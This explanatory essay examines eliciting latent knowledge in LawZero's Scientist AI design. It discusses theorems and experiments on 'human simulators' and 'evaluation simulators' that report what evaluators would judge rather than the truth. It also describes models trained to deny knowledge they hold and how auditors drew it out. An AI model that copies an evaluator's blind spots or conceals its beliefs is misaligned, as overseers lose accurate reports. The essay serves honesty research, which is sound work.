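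How much of that translation the system has already learned by explaining statements depends on the statements. To predict what a guard will write, it has to work out what the camera will show and what the guard will conclude. Neither step requires it to translate the diamond's actual position into human terms. That translation is useful for predicting other records, such as a thief's confession, a jeweller's test of the stone or a later police report, because they depend on where the diamond really was. The more such records there are, the more of the translation the system needs anyway.

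Christiano uses invented numbers to show how much depends on this. In his example, the full translation takes 10,000 bits and the link to human judgement takes 1,000.

| Share of the translation already needed to explain statements | Bits left for the direct reporter | Bits for the simulator | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,000 | Simulator, by 1,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither |
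| 95% | 500 | 1,000 | Direct reporter, by 500 |

If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, either gap in the table makes the option that needs fewer bits overwhelmingly more likely. A modest change in how useful the facts are for explaining statements could therefore reverse the result.

Whether the reporter or the simulator is easier to learn could also vary by subject. Many records about the weather or the safety of a common drug depend on the facts, so training on them would reward the model for learning most of the translation. For thefts that nobody ever discovers, Requirement 4.6 still forces the model to include a variable named "the diamond is safe", but few records would reward the model for connecting it to the diamond. A single rule that links every question to human judgement has to be learned only once, which favors a simulator on all subjects. But if the facts are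 easier to use on most subjects, the model would need another rule to switch to human judgement on the rest, and it might be simpler to use the facts throughout.

All of these figures are illustrative. Nobody can measure how hard the reporter and the simulator are to learn in a Scientist AI until someone trains one, and we can't tell from the arguments so far which link would be shorter. LawZero can partly control the comparison through its choice of records, because a record that fits the facts but not human judgement makes the simulator harder to learn.

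## Can verified facts rule out the simulator?

Most of the Scientist AI's records show only that somebody said something. Verified records instead state facts about the world, in the same factual syntax that users will later use for their questions. They are the proposal's only direct evidence about what is true.

Suppose several engineers read a program and agree that it can handle an empty file, but it crashes when somebody runs it on one. The engineers' opinions enter the dataset as communication acts, while the crash enters as a fact, because the output of an executed program counts as verified. A model that took "the program crashes on an empty file" to mean "people would judge that the program crashes on an empty file" would give this fact a low probability, so training would penalize the model.

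### How much one surprising fact is worth

Suppose the model has worked out what the program does, so the direct reading of the sentence gives the crash a probability of 99%, while the judgement reading gives it 1%. By Bayes' rule, the record of the crash multiplies the odds in favor of the direct reading by 99, which is about 6.6 bits of evidence (log₂ 99).

In one of the earlier examples, the human simulator took 1,000 fewer bits to specify than the direct reading. With 150 independent records like this one, the direct reading makes up 994 of those bits, and one more record puts it ahead. Each further record multiplies the odds in its favor by 99.

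Facts that surprise people less are worth less. In this table, the direct reading always gives the fact 99%.

| Probability under the judgement reading | Bits per record | Records needed to overcome 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 151 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 303 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1,015 |
| 99% | 0 | No number is enough |

Most verified facts can't show whether a model reports its own beliefs or simulates human judgement, because people already believe them. The fact that the Earth orbits the Sun fits both readings equally well, and no number of similar facts would distinguish them. A fact that the model could predict no better than people could doesn't help either. The useful facts are those that the model could have predicted from its other data but that people got wrong.

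The records also have to be independent. If the same program crashes on 150 empty files, people surprised by the first crash will expect the other 149, and a model of their judgement will predict them too. Crashes in 150 unrelated programs would each count as evidence against the simulator.

Even then, a simulator could avoid the penalty by making an exception for software and using human judgement for everything else. If this exception took 50 bits to specify, it would save at least that many after eight surprising crashes. Records about software alone might therefore leave "the diamond is safe" with the wrong meaning. Surprising facts from many subjects, such as medicine, chemistry and history, would be harder to handle this way, because each subject might need its own exception.

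Verified facts are not available for some subjects. Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so there can be no verified record of what somebody really intended. For questions like these, developers have to hope that the model applies the meanings it learned elsewhere.

### Mistakes among the verified facts

Bengio and colleagues assume in their mathematics that only true statements enter the dataset as observations, but they accept that contextualization may occasionally make mistakes. The most harmful mistake would be to mark as verified a false claim that everyone believes. The judgement reading would predict that record and the direct reading would not, so one such mistake would cancel the 6.6 bits of evidence that a surprising fact provides for the direct reading.

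Suppose a dataset of a million verified records contains 200 surprising facts and 60 mistakes of this kind, an error rate of 0.006%. The direct reading gains a net 140 records' worth of evidence, or about 928 bits, which is not enough to overcome a 1,000-bit disadvantage. Without the mistakes, it would have gained 1,326 bits, which is more than enough.

Christiano and colleagues discuss the same problem for the reporter in the SmartVault. They note that a method that needs only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, while getting a billion examples without a mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion. They are fairly optimistic about reaching such rates. Their suggestions include training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people label only the cases they are still sure about, and finding the few examples that most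 influence the reporter's answers, then checking those more carefully or discarding them.

Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest checks that flag suspicious observations. But a true fact that contradicts what everyone believes looks much like a mistake. It would be safer to repeat the measurement than to discard every record that seems implausible to developers, which would remove the evidence against the human simulator and keep the mistakes that support it.

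### A simulator that fits every verified fact

Even a dataset without mistakes does not rule out one other interpretation, in which "x is true" comes to mean "the verification process would record x". The Scientist AI would then be an evaluation simulator, predicting the results of instruments, program runs and curators' decisions instead of what people in general believe.

Surprising facts do not count against the rival meaning. The verification process recorded the crash, so a model that predicts what the process records can also give the crash a probability of 99%. Bengio and colleagues assume that only true statements become observations, but this does not rule out the rival meaning either. The assumption is a strong claim about the reliability of instruments and curators under the intended meaning, but it holds by definition if "true" just means "recorded by the process". If the process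 makes a mistake that the model can predict, the rival meaning fits that record better than the intended one does.

The two meanings lead to different answers only when the process itself reaches a wrong result. Suppose the SmartVault's owners check that the diamond is there by weighing the stone and testing how well it conducts heat, and a thief replaces it with a fake that passes both tests. The process would record that the diamond is there, so the evaluation simulator would answer "yes", while a direct reporter whose model had inferred the theft would answer "no".

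The design already contains part of what this simulator needs. Bengio and colleagues' formal model includes both variables for the world and *selection variables*, which specify which statement became each record. They include these so that the posterior can account for how the data were collected. A model that represents how facts get into the dataset could link questions to that process instead of to the world.

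But selection variables describe only what the process recorded. Users will mostly ask about claims that nobody has checked, so the simulator also needs a rule for what the process would have recorded if it had checked them. That rule could be long, because a blood test, a proof checker and a thermometer work differently and fail in different ways, and the simulator would have to specify which of them would check which claim. Reporting the truth requires no such list, because the truth is the common cause that makes good instruments agree. This is a good reason to think an evaluation simulator would be harder to learn than the intended meaning on subjects with many kinds of instrument. The argument is much weaker where a single kind of check settles nearly every question.

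Developers can also use a better process to expose a worse one. If a laboratory finds that the fake is moissanite, a gemstone that also conducts heat well, its result contradicts what the scale and the heat test would record. A simulator of those two tests then loses bits, but one that simulates the laboratory does not.

Christiano and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to improve the SmartVault's labels. Their most ambitious idea was *imitative generalization*, in which people change their picture of the world in whatever way best predicts what happens next, then label the data using the new picture. This would expose a simulator of anything people could have worked out by ordinary science. In the worst case, though, the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people could use it to label only the footage.

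More cautious records do not remove the difficulty. A curator could write "the scale read 40 grams" instead of "the diamond is on the pedestal". That record would be true even if the thief had swapped the stone, so no false claim would enter the dataset as a certainty. But then no verified record would state where the diamond is, and the model would again have to learn indirectly what "the diamond is on the pedestal" means.

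Developers could also tell the model how reliable each check was, then ask what an ideal check would find. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tried something similar on a small scale by labeling each training example with how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When asked to answer for a strict evaluator that had not appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. However, in three of the nine training runs, the model did not learn to use the labels.

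### A formal model of feedback

Friedl and colleagues study evaluation simulators in general. They represent training with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. A *decision* is something the AI chooses, and a *utility* measures how well the AI does. Arrows into a decision show what the AI can observe when it chooses.

In their example of the engineer who checks an AI's answers about code, the part of the diagram that matters most is

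correctness of the code → engineer's verdict → reward ← AI's answer

The reward is 1 if the AI's answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs directly from correctness to reward, because developers can reward only what they can observe. When the bugs become too subtle for the engineer, the engineer has to guess, and the arrow from correctness to the verdict disappears too.

In this framework, an *agent* is a rule for how to behave under every possible change to the environment. It is *robustly capable* if its behavior earns the highest expected reward under each of those changes. For example, suppose an AI answers questions about the weather using reports from one station, and developers check its answers against reports from another. If the first station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable AI stops relying on that gauge. An agent is *honest* if it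 always gives the answer that is most probable under its own model of the world.

Theorem 4.1 is encouraging because it shows that, in suitable environments, any AI above a certain level of capability will always guess the answer correctly if its observations are enough to settle the question. Its honest answers are then also the true ones. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper, which shows that an agent whose behavior is nearly optimal under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate model of that environment. In this case a perfectly accurate model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so an AI whose probabilities are off by less than one half must consider the true answer the most probable.

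The condition about what the AI observes is important. Even the best football referee will sometimes make an honest mistake when relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Where the condition holds, developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers during training.

### How training can go wrong

The remaining results concern evaluators who make mistakes, either during training or afterwards.

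Theorem 5.1 covers mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer overlooks one kind of bug and approves 95% of the programs that contain it. An AI that has noticed this earns an average reward of 0.95 on these programs by calling them correct, and 0.05 by reporting the bug. Calling them correct is dishonest but earns the highest reward, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest about these programs.

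Mistakes that the AI can't predict are less harmful. If the engineer misjudged a random 5% of all programs, the AI couldn't tell which ones. The true answer would still match the verdict 95% of the time, and an AI that knew the answer would do best by giving it.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that an AI trained with learnable mistakes is an evaluation simulator. Their proof shows this only for questions that the evaluator gets wrong in training. An AI could in principle copy the engineer's one blind spot and answer all other questions honestly.

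Lemma 1 concerns two goals that require the same behavior in every training situation but different behavior elsewhere. In the proof, an agent pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere, so its behavior in training is also perfect for the first goal. If the training strategy may produce any agent that performs perfectly in training, it may produce this one, which will do badly at the first goal in new situations.

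Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty:

1. The engineer judges every training program correctly but would misjudge some programs outside the training set.
2. "Give the true answer" and "give the engineer's verdict" therefore call for the same answers during training.
3. They call for different answers on the programs that the engineer would misjudge.
4. By Lemma 1, a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce one that gives the engineer's verdict.

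So perfect feedback during training does not rule out an evaluation simulator if the evaluator is fallible anywhere else.

### Why "may produce" is weaker than "will produce"

Theorem 5.1 guarantees dishonesty, while Theorem 5.2 shows only that developers cannot rule it out. A strategy that produced an honest AI in 999,999 of every million training runs would be consistent with Theorem 5.2. The theorem gives no probability of dishonesty, and the same assumptions imply that the strategy may produce an honest AI.

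The formal definition of indifference further weakens the conclusion. A strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, it may produce either. Even if gradient descent strongly favored honest systems, the strategy would still count as indifferent if nobody knew this. The theorem is therefore partly about what developers can guarantee, as well as what training does.

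The paper's abstract leaves out this condition, so its claim that feedback on behavior can never guarantee honesty is broader than the theorem. The theorem allows for a strategy that is certain to produce an honest agent if something besides correct answers favors honesty and the developers know it.

Much of the theorem's conclusion is also already in its assumption. If training may produce any agent that does perfectly in training, and a simulator does perfectly in training, then training may produce a simulator. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a successful proposal needs a reason why training would not produce the simulator, even though the simulator's answers are just as good.

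### Do the theorems apply to the Scientist AI?

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems, including the Scientist AI that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues described in February 2025. The Friedl paper appeared in June 2026, a month before Bengio and colleagues published a more detailed design. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers, as an independent researcher on the first and a member of LawZero on the second. The two papers are compatible, since Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved ELK. But Friedl and colleagues extend their results to non-agentic systems in a single remark, and their theorems rely on two assumptions that the newer design does not obviously meet.

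The first is that the AI learns from feedback on its answers. The SAI Predictor gets no such feedback, because its target is the posterior, which depends only on the prior and the dataset.

Training on communication acts avoids the dishonesty that Theorem 5.1 guarantees when an AI is rewarded for matching fallible judgements. In the code example, an AI rewarded for matching the engineer has to copy the engineer's blind spot. The Scientist AI's dataset would instead record that the engineer approved the program, which is true whether or not the program has a bug. The model could give this record a probability of 95% and still give the bug a probability of 99%. It would not be penalised for being right where the engineer was wrong.

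Verified records bring back some of the problem, because the verification process plays a role like the evaluator's. The objective rewards the Predictor for giving a high probability to whatever the process records as a fact. If the process makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, the model fits the data better by predicting those mistakes than by predicting the truth, much as in Theorem 5.1. If the process makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, the truth and the process's verdict fit the data equally well, as in Theorem 5.2. Neither conclusion follows from the theorems themselves, but both rest on the same reasoning.

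The second assumption is that the prior is indifferent between the readings, but a description-length prior favors whichever reading takes fewer bits. The prior and the dataset also determine a single posterior, so with enough computation the training objective leads to only one set of answers. If LawZero could show that the direct reading takes fewer bits, Theorem 5.2 would not apply.

Nobody can currently show this. As far as the developers know, the posterior could favor either meaning, which is close to what Friedl and colleagues mean by indifference. Their proof requires only that the evaluation simulator be among the agents the strategy may produce, not that the strategy be indifferent between all capable agents. A preference for short descriptions rules out many strange and complicated systems, but it rules out the simulator only if the simulator's description is longer.

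The two papers also define an honest answer differently. Friedl and colleagues consider systems that assert a single value, such as "the code is correct", whereas the SAI Predictor gives a probability. In the earlier case where the posterior gave "the diamond is safe" 51%, an agent that was honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense would just answer "safe", and the user would not learn how uncertain that answer was, as they would from the Predictor's probability.

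Friedl and colleagues mention *proper scoring rules*, which reward forecasters most when they report the probabilities they actually believe. Calculating the reward requires the true outcome, so developers could apply such a rule to verified facts, but not to a theft that nobody has discovered.

### What the theorems leave out

Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside and also assume that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. In their framework, "is the code correct?" is always about the code. An evaluation simulator interprets the question correctly and represents the answer internally, but it gives the engineer's verdict because that is what it has learned to aim for.

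The main worry about the Scientist AI is instead that "the diamond is safe" could come to refer to people's judgement or to the result of a verification process. Its Predictor would then be a simulator, even though it is not supposed to aim for anything. The theorems assume that each question has its intended meaning, so they can't show how likely this change in meaning is. Removing every reward for pleasing an evaluator would not be enough to prevent it.

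The theorems also don't show how a developer might find a strategy that is not indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computation, to provide feedback during training. Such feedback could distinguish a direct reporter from a simulator even when they give identical answers, but only if researchers can identify what the network believes without relying on its answers.

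## What do experiments on language models show?

With a trained Scientist AI, researchers could test whether "x is true" means that x is true or only that people would judge it true. The test would need a question that people get wrong, that the developers know the answer to, and that the training data never answer directly.

### The experiment that would answer the question

Developers would choose a subject on which people share a mistaken belief and leave every verified record about that subject out of the training data. The remaining records would need enough clues to expose the mistake. After training a model on this contextualized data, developers would ask it about the subject in factual syntax.

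The history of medicine includes suitable mistakes. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, but a bacterium causes many of them. A dataset that ended in 1980 would include what doctors said, how their patients fared, and scattered reports of bacteria in the stomach.

If the model gave stress and acid as the cause of ulcers, it might be a human simulator, or it might have failed to work out the truth. Developers could tell which by also asking it to predict something that depends on the real cause, such as whether antibiotics would stop ulcers from coming back.

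| Prediction about antibiotics | Answer about the cause | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Bacteria | The model is a direct reporter on this subject |
| Right | Stress and acid | The model is a human simulator on this subject |
| Wrong | Stress and acid | The model may not have worked out the cause |

A simulated world would give developers more control. They could generate records from thousands of SmartVaults in which every guard trusts the cameras, then withhold the true locations of some of the diamonds.

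No result of this kind, from LawZero or anyone else, was known by early December 2026. Bengio and colleagues leave tests of their assumptions about meaning to future work. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components of the Scientist AI at scale. Fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data would take less computing power, but that model would already have read about the bacterium, so the simulated vaults would suit it better.

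### Why ordinary test questions are not enough

Researchers have studied related questions in existing language models, often using a *probe*. This is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. A problem with all these experiments is that truth and educated opinion agree on almost every question in a typical test.

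Suppose a test has 1,000 statements and educated people are wrong about five of them. If the researchers take their labels from reference books, the labels will be wrong about the same five. A probe that perfectly tracks educated opinion then scores 100%, while one that perfectly tracks the truth scores 99.5%.

Correct labels would reverse the two scores, but the difference would still be hard to detect. Real probes make other mistakes too, and the score of a probe that is right 95% of the time varies by about 0.7 percentage points between tests of this size. To distinguish the two probes, researchers need many questions that educated people get wrong, with answers from a more reliable source.

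If people still know the answers, making the test harder for the language model doesn't help show whether it reports its own beliefs or simulates human judgement. Such a test may show that the model contains information that its answers leave out, but not that it would report something people don't know.

### Does predicting text create a truth variable?

Bengio and colleagues expect that a model which explains statements will represent whether they are true. Some evidence suggests that ordinary language models already do something like this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied why the activations for true and false statements often fall on opposite sides of a single boundary.

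Their explanation is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next sentence better.

To test this, they trained small networks on pairs of made-up facts. Each example gave two subjects, each with an attribute, in the same form as "the capital of France is Paris" followed by "Churchill's nationality is British". In some examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that had memorized the correct attributes could use the first one to tell whether the example was correct or random, then adjust its confidence about the second.

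When there are very many possible attributes, knowing the kind of example saves this many bits on the second attribute:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of examples that are true. The saving is one bit if half of them are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even when 99% of the examples were true, a one-layer network learned to separate true examples from false ones. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training data, and the separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500 batches.

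The network does this by comparing the attribute it expects with the one it reads:

1. It adds the two together with opposite signs, so they largely cancel if they match.
2. A later step rescales the result to a fixed length. If the attributes matched, little else is left, so this step amplifies the network's prediction for the second attribute.
3. If they did not match, the leftover terms take up much of the fixed length, and the network makes a less confident prediction.

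Small networks trained on simple English sentences behaved similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences about which language a person speaks. A probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. When a new sentence followed two false ones, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable than when it followed true ones. Shifting the model's activations from the "false" side towards the "true" side tended to make the correct answer more probable, so the model's predictions depend on the difference between the two sides.

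The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, annotators marked about 2% of the events mentioned as certainly not having happened, and two such events appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But this figure may also include true reports, such as an article correctly saying that an attack did not take place.

These experiments support the idea that a network can learn to infer a hidden variable that nobody labeled by predicting text. But Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject in the training data. If nine in ten texts repeated the same mistake, the network would memorize the mistake and treat the correction as false. Its variable would then be a belief latent, even though a probe would still find it and the network would still predict better with it.

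In one experiment, networks with trainable attention did not learn to separate true from false when every training example was true. Contextualized records are also all meant to be true, so a Scientist AI would have to learn the difference from the claims inside them. This is one reason to require a truth latent for each claim.

### Truthful speakers

Another explanation, which Ravfogel and colleagues trace to Joshi and others, is that a language model infers what kind of writer produced a text. An encyclopedia's formal style suggests a more reliable writer than the casual style of a social media post does. Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data contained no differences in style, so their networks must have relied on the facts alone, but real models could use both style and facts.

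A Scientist AI would have more information to work with, because each communication act includes its source. But it could correctly infer that a speaker is truthful and still not know whether the speaker's claims are true. In 1980, for example, a sincere and well-informed doctor would still have blamed ulcers on stress and acid. A model that answered factual questions as its most truthful speaker would be a human simulator, because it would reproduce an expert's judgement.

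Language models can also pick up beliefs from text that expresses them only indirectly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), training on first-person reactions shifted six models' responses by 14 to 23 points at levels of the test that the training had not covered. Removing the test items most similar to the training data hardly changed the result. This is encouraging for a design that must infer what lies behind people's statements, but the models took on the speakers' beliefs whether or not they were true. Contextualization is supposed to prevent this by attributing each statement to someone, but the experiment did not test that.

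### Weighing claims by their sources

*Latent Coherence* gave attributed claims to seven models released by late 2026 and asked them what was true. In one kind of problem, the model received reports about a claim from up to three sources, along with each source's record of past accuracy. The hidden variable was whether one of the sources was careful or careless.

The study asked each model for the probability that the claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability that the claim was true if the source was careful and if it was not. It asked each question separately, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose a model gave a 60% chance that the source was careful, a 90% chance that the claim was true if the source was careful, and a 50% chance if it was not. Together, these answers imply a 74% chance that the claim is true (0.6 × 0.9 +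 0.4 × 0.5). If the model gave 80% when asked directly, that answer would differ from the implied probability by six percentage points.

The study measured this gap in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. In these units, the gap in the example is 0.34. The average gaps were much smaller for the best models:

| Model | Average gap (log-odds) | Typical change from rewording (log-odds) |
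|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

For the first two models, the average gap was less than two percentage points. All seven models were nearly consistent on artificial problems that stated every probability. They were less consistent on claims with several linked parts when reliability was described only in words. The average gap on these claims reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

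Within each model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This is useful because developers can measure the gap without knowing the right answer. More reasoning did not reliably improve consistency, as the two most consistent models used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

So today's best models can already infer a hidden truth from attributed claims, at least in short problems, without LawZero's training. But the study computed its correct probabilities from what the records should lead a reader to believe, so a model that simulated a careful human reader would get a perfect score.

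### Reading knowledge that the answers do not reveal

A human simulator may have worked out the truth without reporting it, and researchers might be able to find that truth in its activations. In 2022, Burns and colleagues developed an early method for doing this without labels, which looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites this work as part of the evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

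The opinions of educated people are usually consistent in this way too, so a direction that tracks what people judge true would meet the same condition as one that tracks the truth.

Mallen and Belrose's "quirky" language models are closer to the case of a flawed judge because they learned to give systematically wrong answers in certain contexts. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes the main finding, that probes could recover the correct answers from the activations even when the model's output was wrong.

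This is good evidence that a network can keep the right answer while giving someone else's wrong one. But in those experiments, the wrong answers belonged to one artificial character, and the researchers knew the right ones. A probe could distinguish the character's mistakes from educated opinion but fail to detect where educated opinion is itself wrong. In the ulcer example, that would be like telling an unreliable doctor's views from the profession's.

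More recent methods try to get explanations in ordinary language. LatentQA and activation oracles train a decoder to interpret another model's activations. *Split Personality Training* instead trains an alternate personality within the model, which can use that model's internal states. All of these are reporters in the ELK sense, because they turn internal computation into words. If developers train them on answers that people can check, they could learn to describe what a person would conclude from the situation rather than what the model believes.

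In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then gave an AI auditor various tools for discovering the secret. In every setting, the most effective tools worked by starting the model's reply with chosen words and letting the model continue, which often led it to reveal what it knew.

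A model's direct denial is therefore poor evidence that it lacks knowledge. But Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets themselves, so they could check the auditor's guesses, and people can easily describe a user's gender. A human simulator might not reveal anything this way, because it could continue the reply with the human verdict too.

Developers could also infer a model's beliefs from its behavior. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested how well a single hidden belief, inferred from data, could predict a model's actions. More capable models more closely followed a rule of acting whenever this belief passed a threshold, and their actions were easier to predict in settings that the researchers had not used to infer the belief. A similar method could help with the ulcer test, where a model's prediction about antibiotics might reveal a belief that its answer about the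 cause does not. This would work only if the developers knew which predictions depended on the truth and which could come from human judgement alone.

### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

Other experiments train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The weak model stands in for people who supervise an AI that knows more than they do. If the strong model copies every mistake, it has become an evaluation simulator, but if it gives the correct answers instead, it has learned to answer more accurately than its labels.

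In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model corrected some of its weak supervisor's mistakes without seeing the right answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* says the strong model did even better if it first had unsupervised training related to the task. This suggests that the supervisor's labels helped the strong model find a concept it had already learned, and that this concept was easier to use than a detailed model of the supervisor's mistakes.

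However, the strong model still copied some of the mistakes. Models are most likely to copy simple, systematic mistakes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, because learning one short rule can reduce training loss a lot. The rule "answer as people would judge" is also short, and it would apply to far more questions.

The success is also ambiguous because a strong language model has read a great deal of text by people who know more than its weak supervisor, so it could have corrected the mistakes by answering as those people would. To show that the model had learned to report the truth, the experiment would need to use mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Unlike that model, the Scientist AI starts from random weights, so it would have no existing concept of truth for its records to refer to and would have to learn one from the same records that are supposed to give "x is true" its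 meaning.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tells the model about the supervisor's weakness instead of relying on the model to ignore it. In the experiment with sums, the model earned a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s for accepting one, and a label gave the value of s. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, while the strict evaluator in the test had an s of 0. The labels made the model accept fewer wrong answers.

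However, whenever s was below 1 in training, the model earned more by rejecting a wrong answer than by accepting it. So although the strict evaluator was new, the model had already been trained with evaluators who favored the truth. With a human simulator, the worry is about questions that every available evaluator gets wrong.

Another experiment in the same paper trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted articles, each labeled with one of four political positions. When then asked to write for an unbiased evaluator, the model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% when trained without labels. The original model, before any of this training, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, although it refused more often. Adding labels therefore prevented slightly less than half of the drop in even-handedness caused by the slanted articles.

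This is modest support for contextualization, which also tells the model where each statement comes from, so that it can learn that a source is biased without adopting the bias. But the instruction to "answer for an ideal evaluator" still refers to an evaluator, and people can already judge sums and political balance quite well.

### The tests LawZero's researchers propose

Each test that Bengio and colleagues suggest for a trained Scientist AI could reveal a real fault, but some kind of simulator could still pass it.

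| Test | What it could reveal | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Read samples of the Explainer's hidden statements | Explanations that rely only on speakers' habits and motives | "The diamond is safe" used to mean "people would judge it safe", because the words look the same |
| Compare a factual question with "would this source say so?" | A truth latent that copies one source | A simulator of well-informed people in general |
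| Check paraphrases and translations | Answers that depend on wording or language | A simulator that understands language well |
| Check contradictions and entailments | Answers that reproduce people's logical mistakes | A simulator of a careful reasoner |
| Use factual syntax on subjects known mainly from communication acts | A failure to apply factual syntax outside the subjects with verified facts | Any simulator, unless the developers know answers that people get wrong |

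In *Latent Coherence*, rewording a question typically changed Claude Haiku 5.5's answer by 0.64 in log-odds, enough to move a 50% answer to about 65%. So developers would need to ask each question in several ways before treating a difference as a fault. The study used three wordings and subtracted the part of the inconsistency that came from rewording.

Developers could learn more from a *minimal pair* (two questions that differ in one respect) if they used it to test a broader rival interpretation than what a single source would say. For example, they could ask "is the diamond safe?" and "will everyone who ever looks into it conclude that the diamond is safe?" If a model that reports its own beliefs had detected a theft that no investigator would ever discover, it might answer 2% to the first question and 99.5% to the second. A model that took the first question to mean the second would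 give nearly the same answer to both. A large difference would therefore be good evidence that the model doesn't interpret the first question that way, at least when asked about diamonds.

Matching answers would be much harder to interpret, because a direct reporter also gives a high probability to both when the diamond really is safe. Developers would have to use cases in which they expected the answers to differ, and they would need to know the truth to check the model's factual answer. A model might also pass by taking "safe" to mean what some ideal inspector would report, even if that inspector could be fooled in ways that real people had not thought of.

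The test on subjects known mainly from communication acts comes closest to settling the matter. If developers withheld verified facts about such a subject and tested the model only on those that contradicted what people believed, the test would become the ulcer experiment. This would take a lot of measurement. If people are wrong about 1% of the claims, developers would have to check about 10,000 claims to find 100 useful questions. Outside a simulated world, they could include only mistakes that somebody eventually discovered, so they could not ask about a theft that nobody ever discovered.

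## Would a partly honest predictor be enough for safety?

No experiment has yet shown whether a Scientist AI would report its own beliefs on questions that people get wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept that their design might leave some of the AI's knowledge hidden, and so might not fully solve ELK. But they argue that safety doesn't require a full solution, because a system could fail to reveal some of what it knows without ever approving a dangerous plan.

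### Silence and false confidence

In his talk on ELK, Bengio treated the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true" if the probability it assigns to a statement is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. He claimed that people can trust a "true" or "false" but learn nothing from "unknown", because the AI may have worked out the answer without revealing it.

A safety check can use this asymmetry. Suppose the SmartVault's owners ask the AI whether a plan will lose the diamond, and go ahead only if the answer is a confident "false". If the AI has detected a theft but answers "unknown", they still reject the plan. Withheld knowledge therefore doesn't make the system less safe, though it does make it less useful, because the owners will also reject some good plans.

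Christiano and colleagues also think that complete answers may be unnecessary, because honest answers to very narrow questions might be enough to keep even a powerful AI safe. But those questions matter most when people would otherwise be fooled, so a partly honest predictor has to be honest in exactly the cases where a human simulator goes wrong.

In slides from October 2025, Bengio explains why he trusts the confident answers. The classifier trains only on true statements and can answer "I don't know". With enough data, it should learn to accept every fact that human science can observe. It might also accept other statements, but Bengio assumes that those would all be true.

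The set of everything that people would eventually judge true contains the facts of human science, but also falsehoods such as "the diamond is safe" after an undetectable theft. A classifier that accepted this whole set could fit the same training examples as one that accepted only truths. Training on true statements therefore doesn't establish the asymmetry unless something else, such as semantic anchoring, keeps the classifier from accepting convincing falsehoods.

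### What epistemic caution guarantees

Bengio and colleagues express the asymmetry formally as *epistemic caution*. Their Definition 4.2 uses a number ρ between 0 and 1 to set how confident an answer must be before it can count as a failure. A Predictor Q fails on a query if either of these holds:

- Q(y | x) > 1 − ρ/2, but P_n(y | x) < 1 − ρ
- Q(y | x) < ρ/2, but P_n(y | x) > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, Q fails if it assigns a probability above 95% when the exact posterior P_n is below 90%, or below 5% when P_n is above 10%. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of queries in use on which Q fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

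An answer of 50% never counts as a failure, even if P_n is 99.9%. A Predictor that answered 50% to everything would be perfectly cautious but useless.

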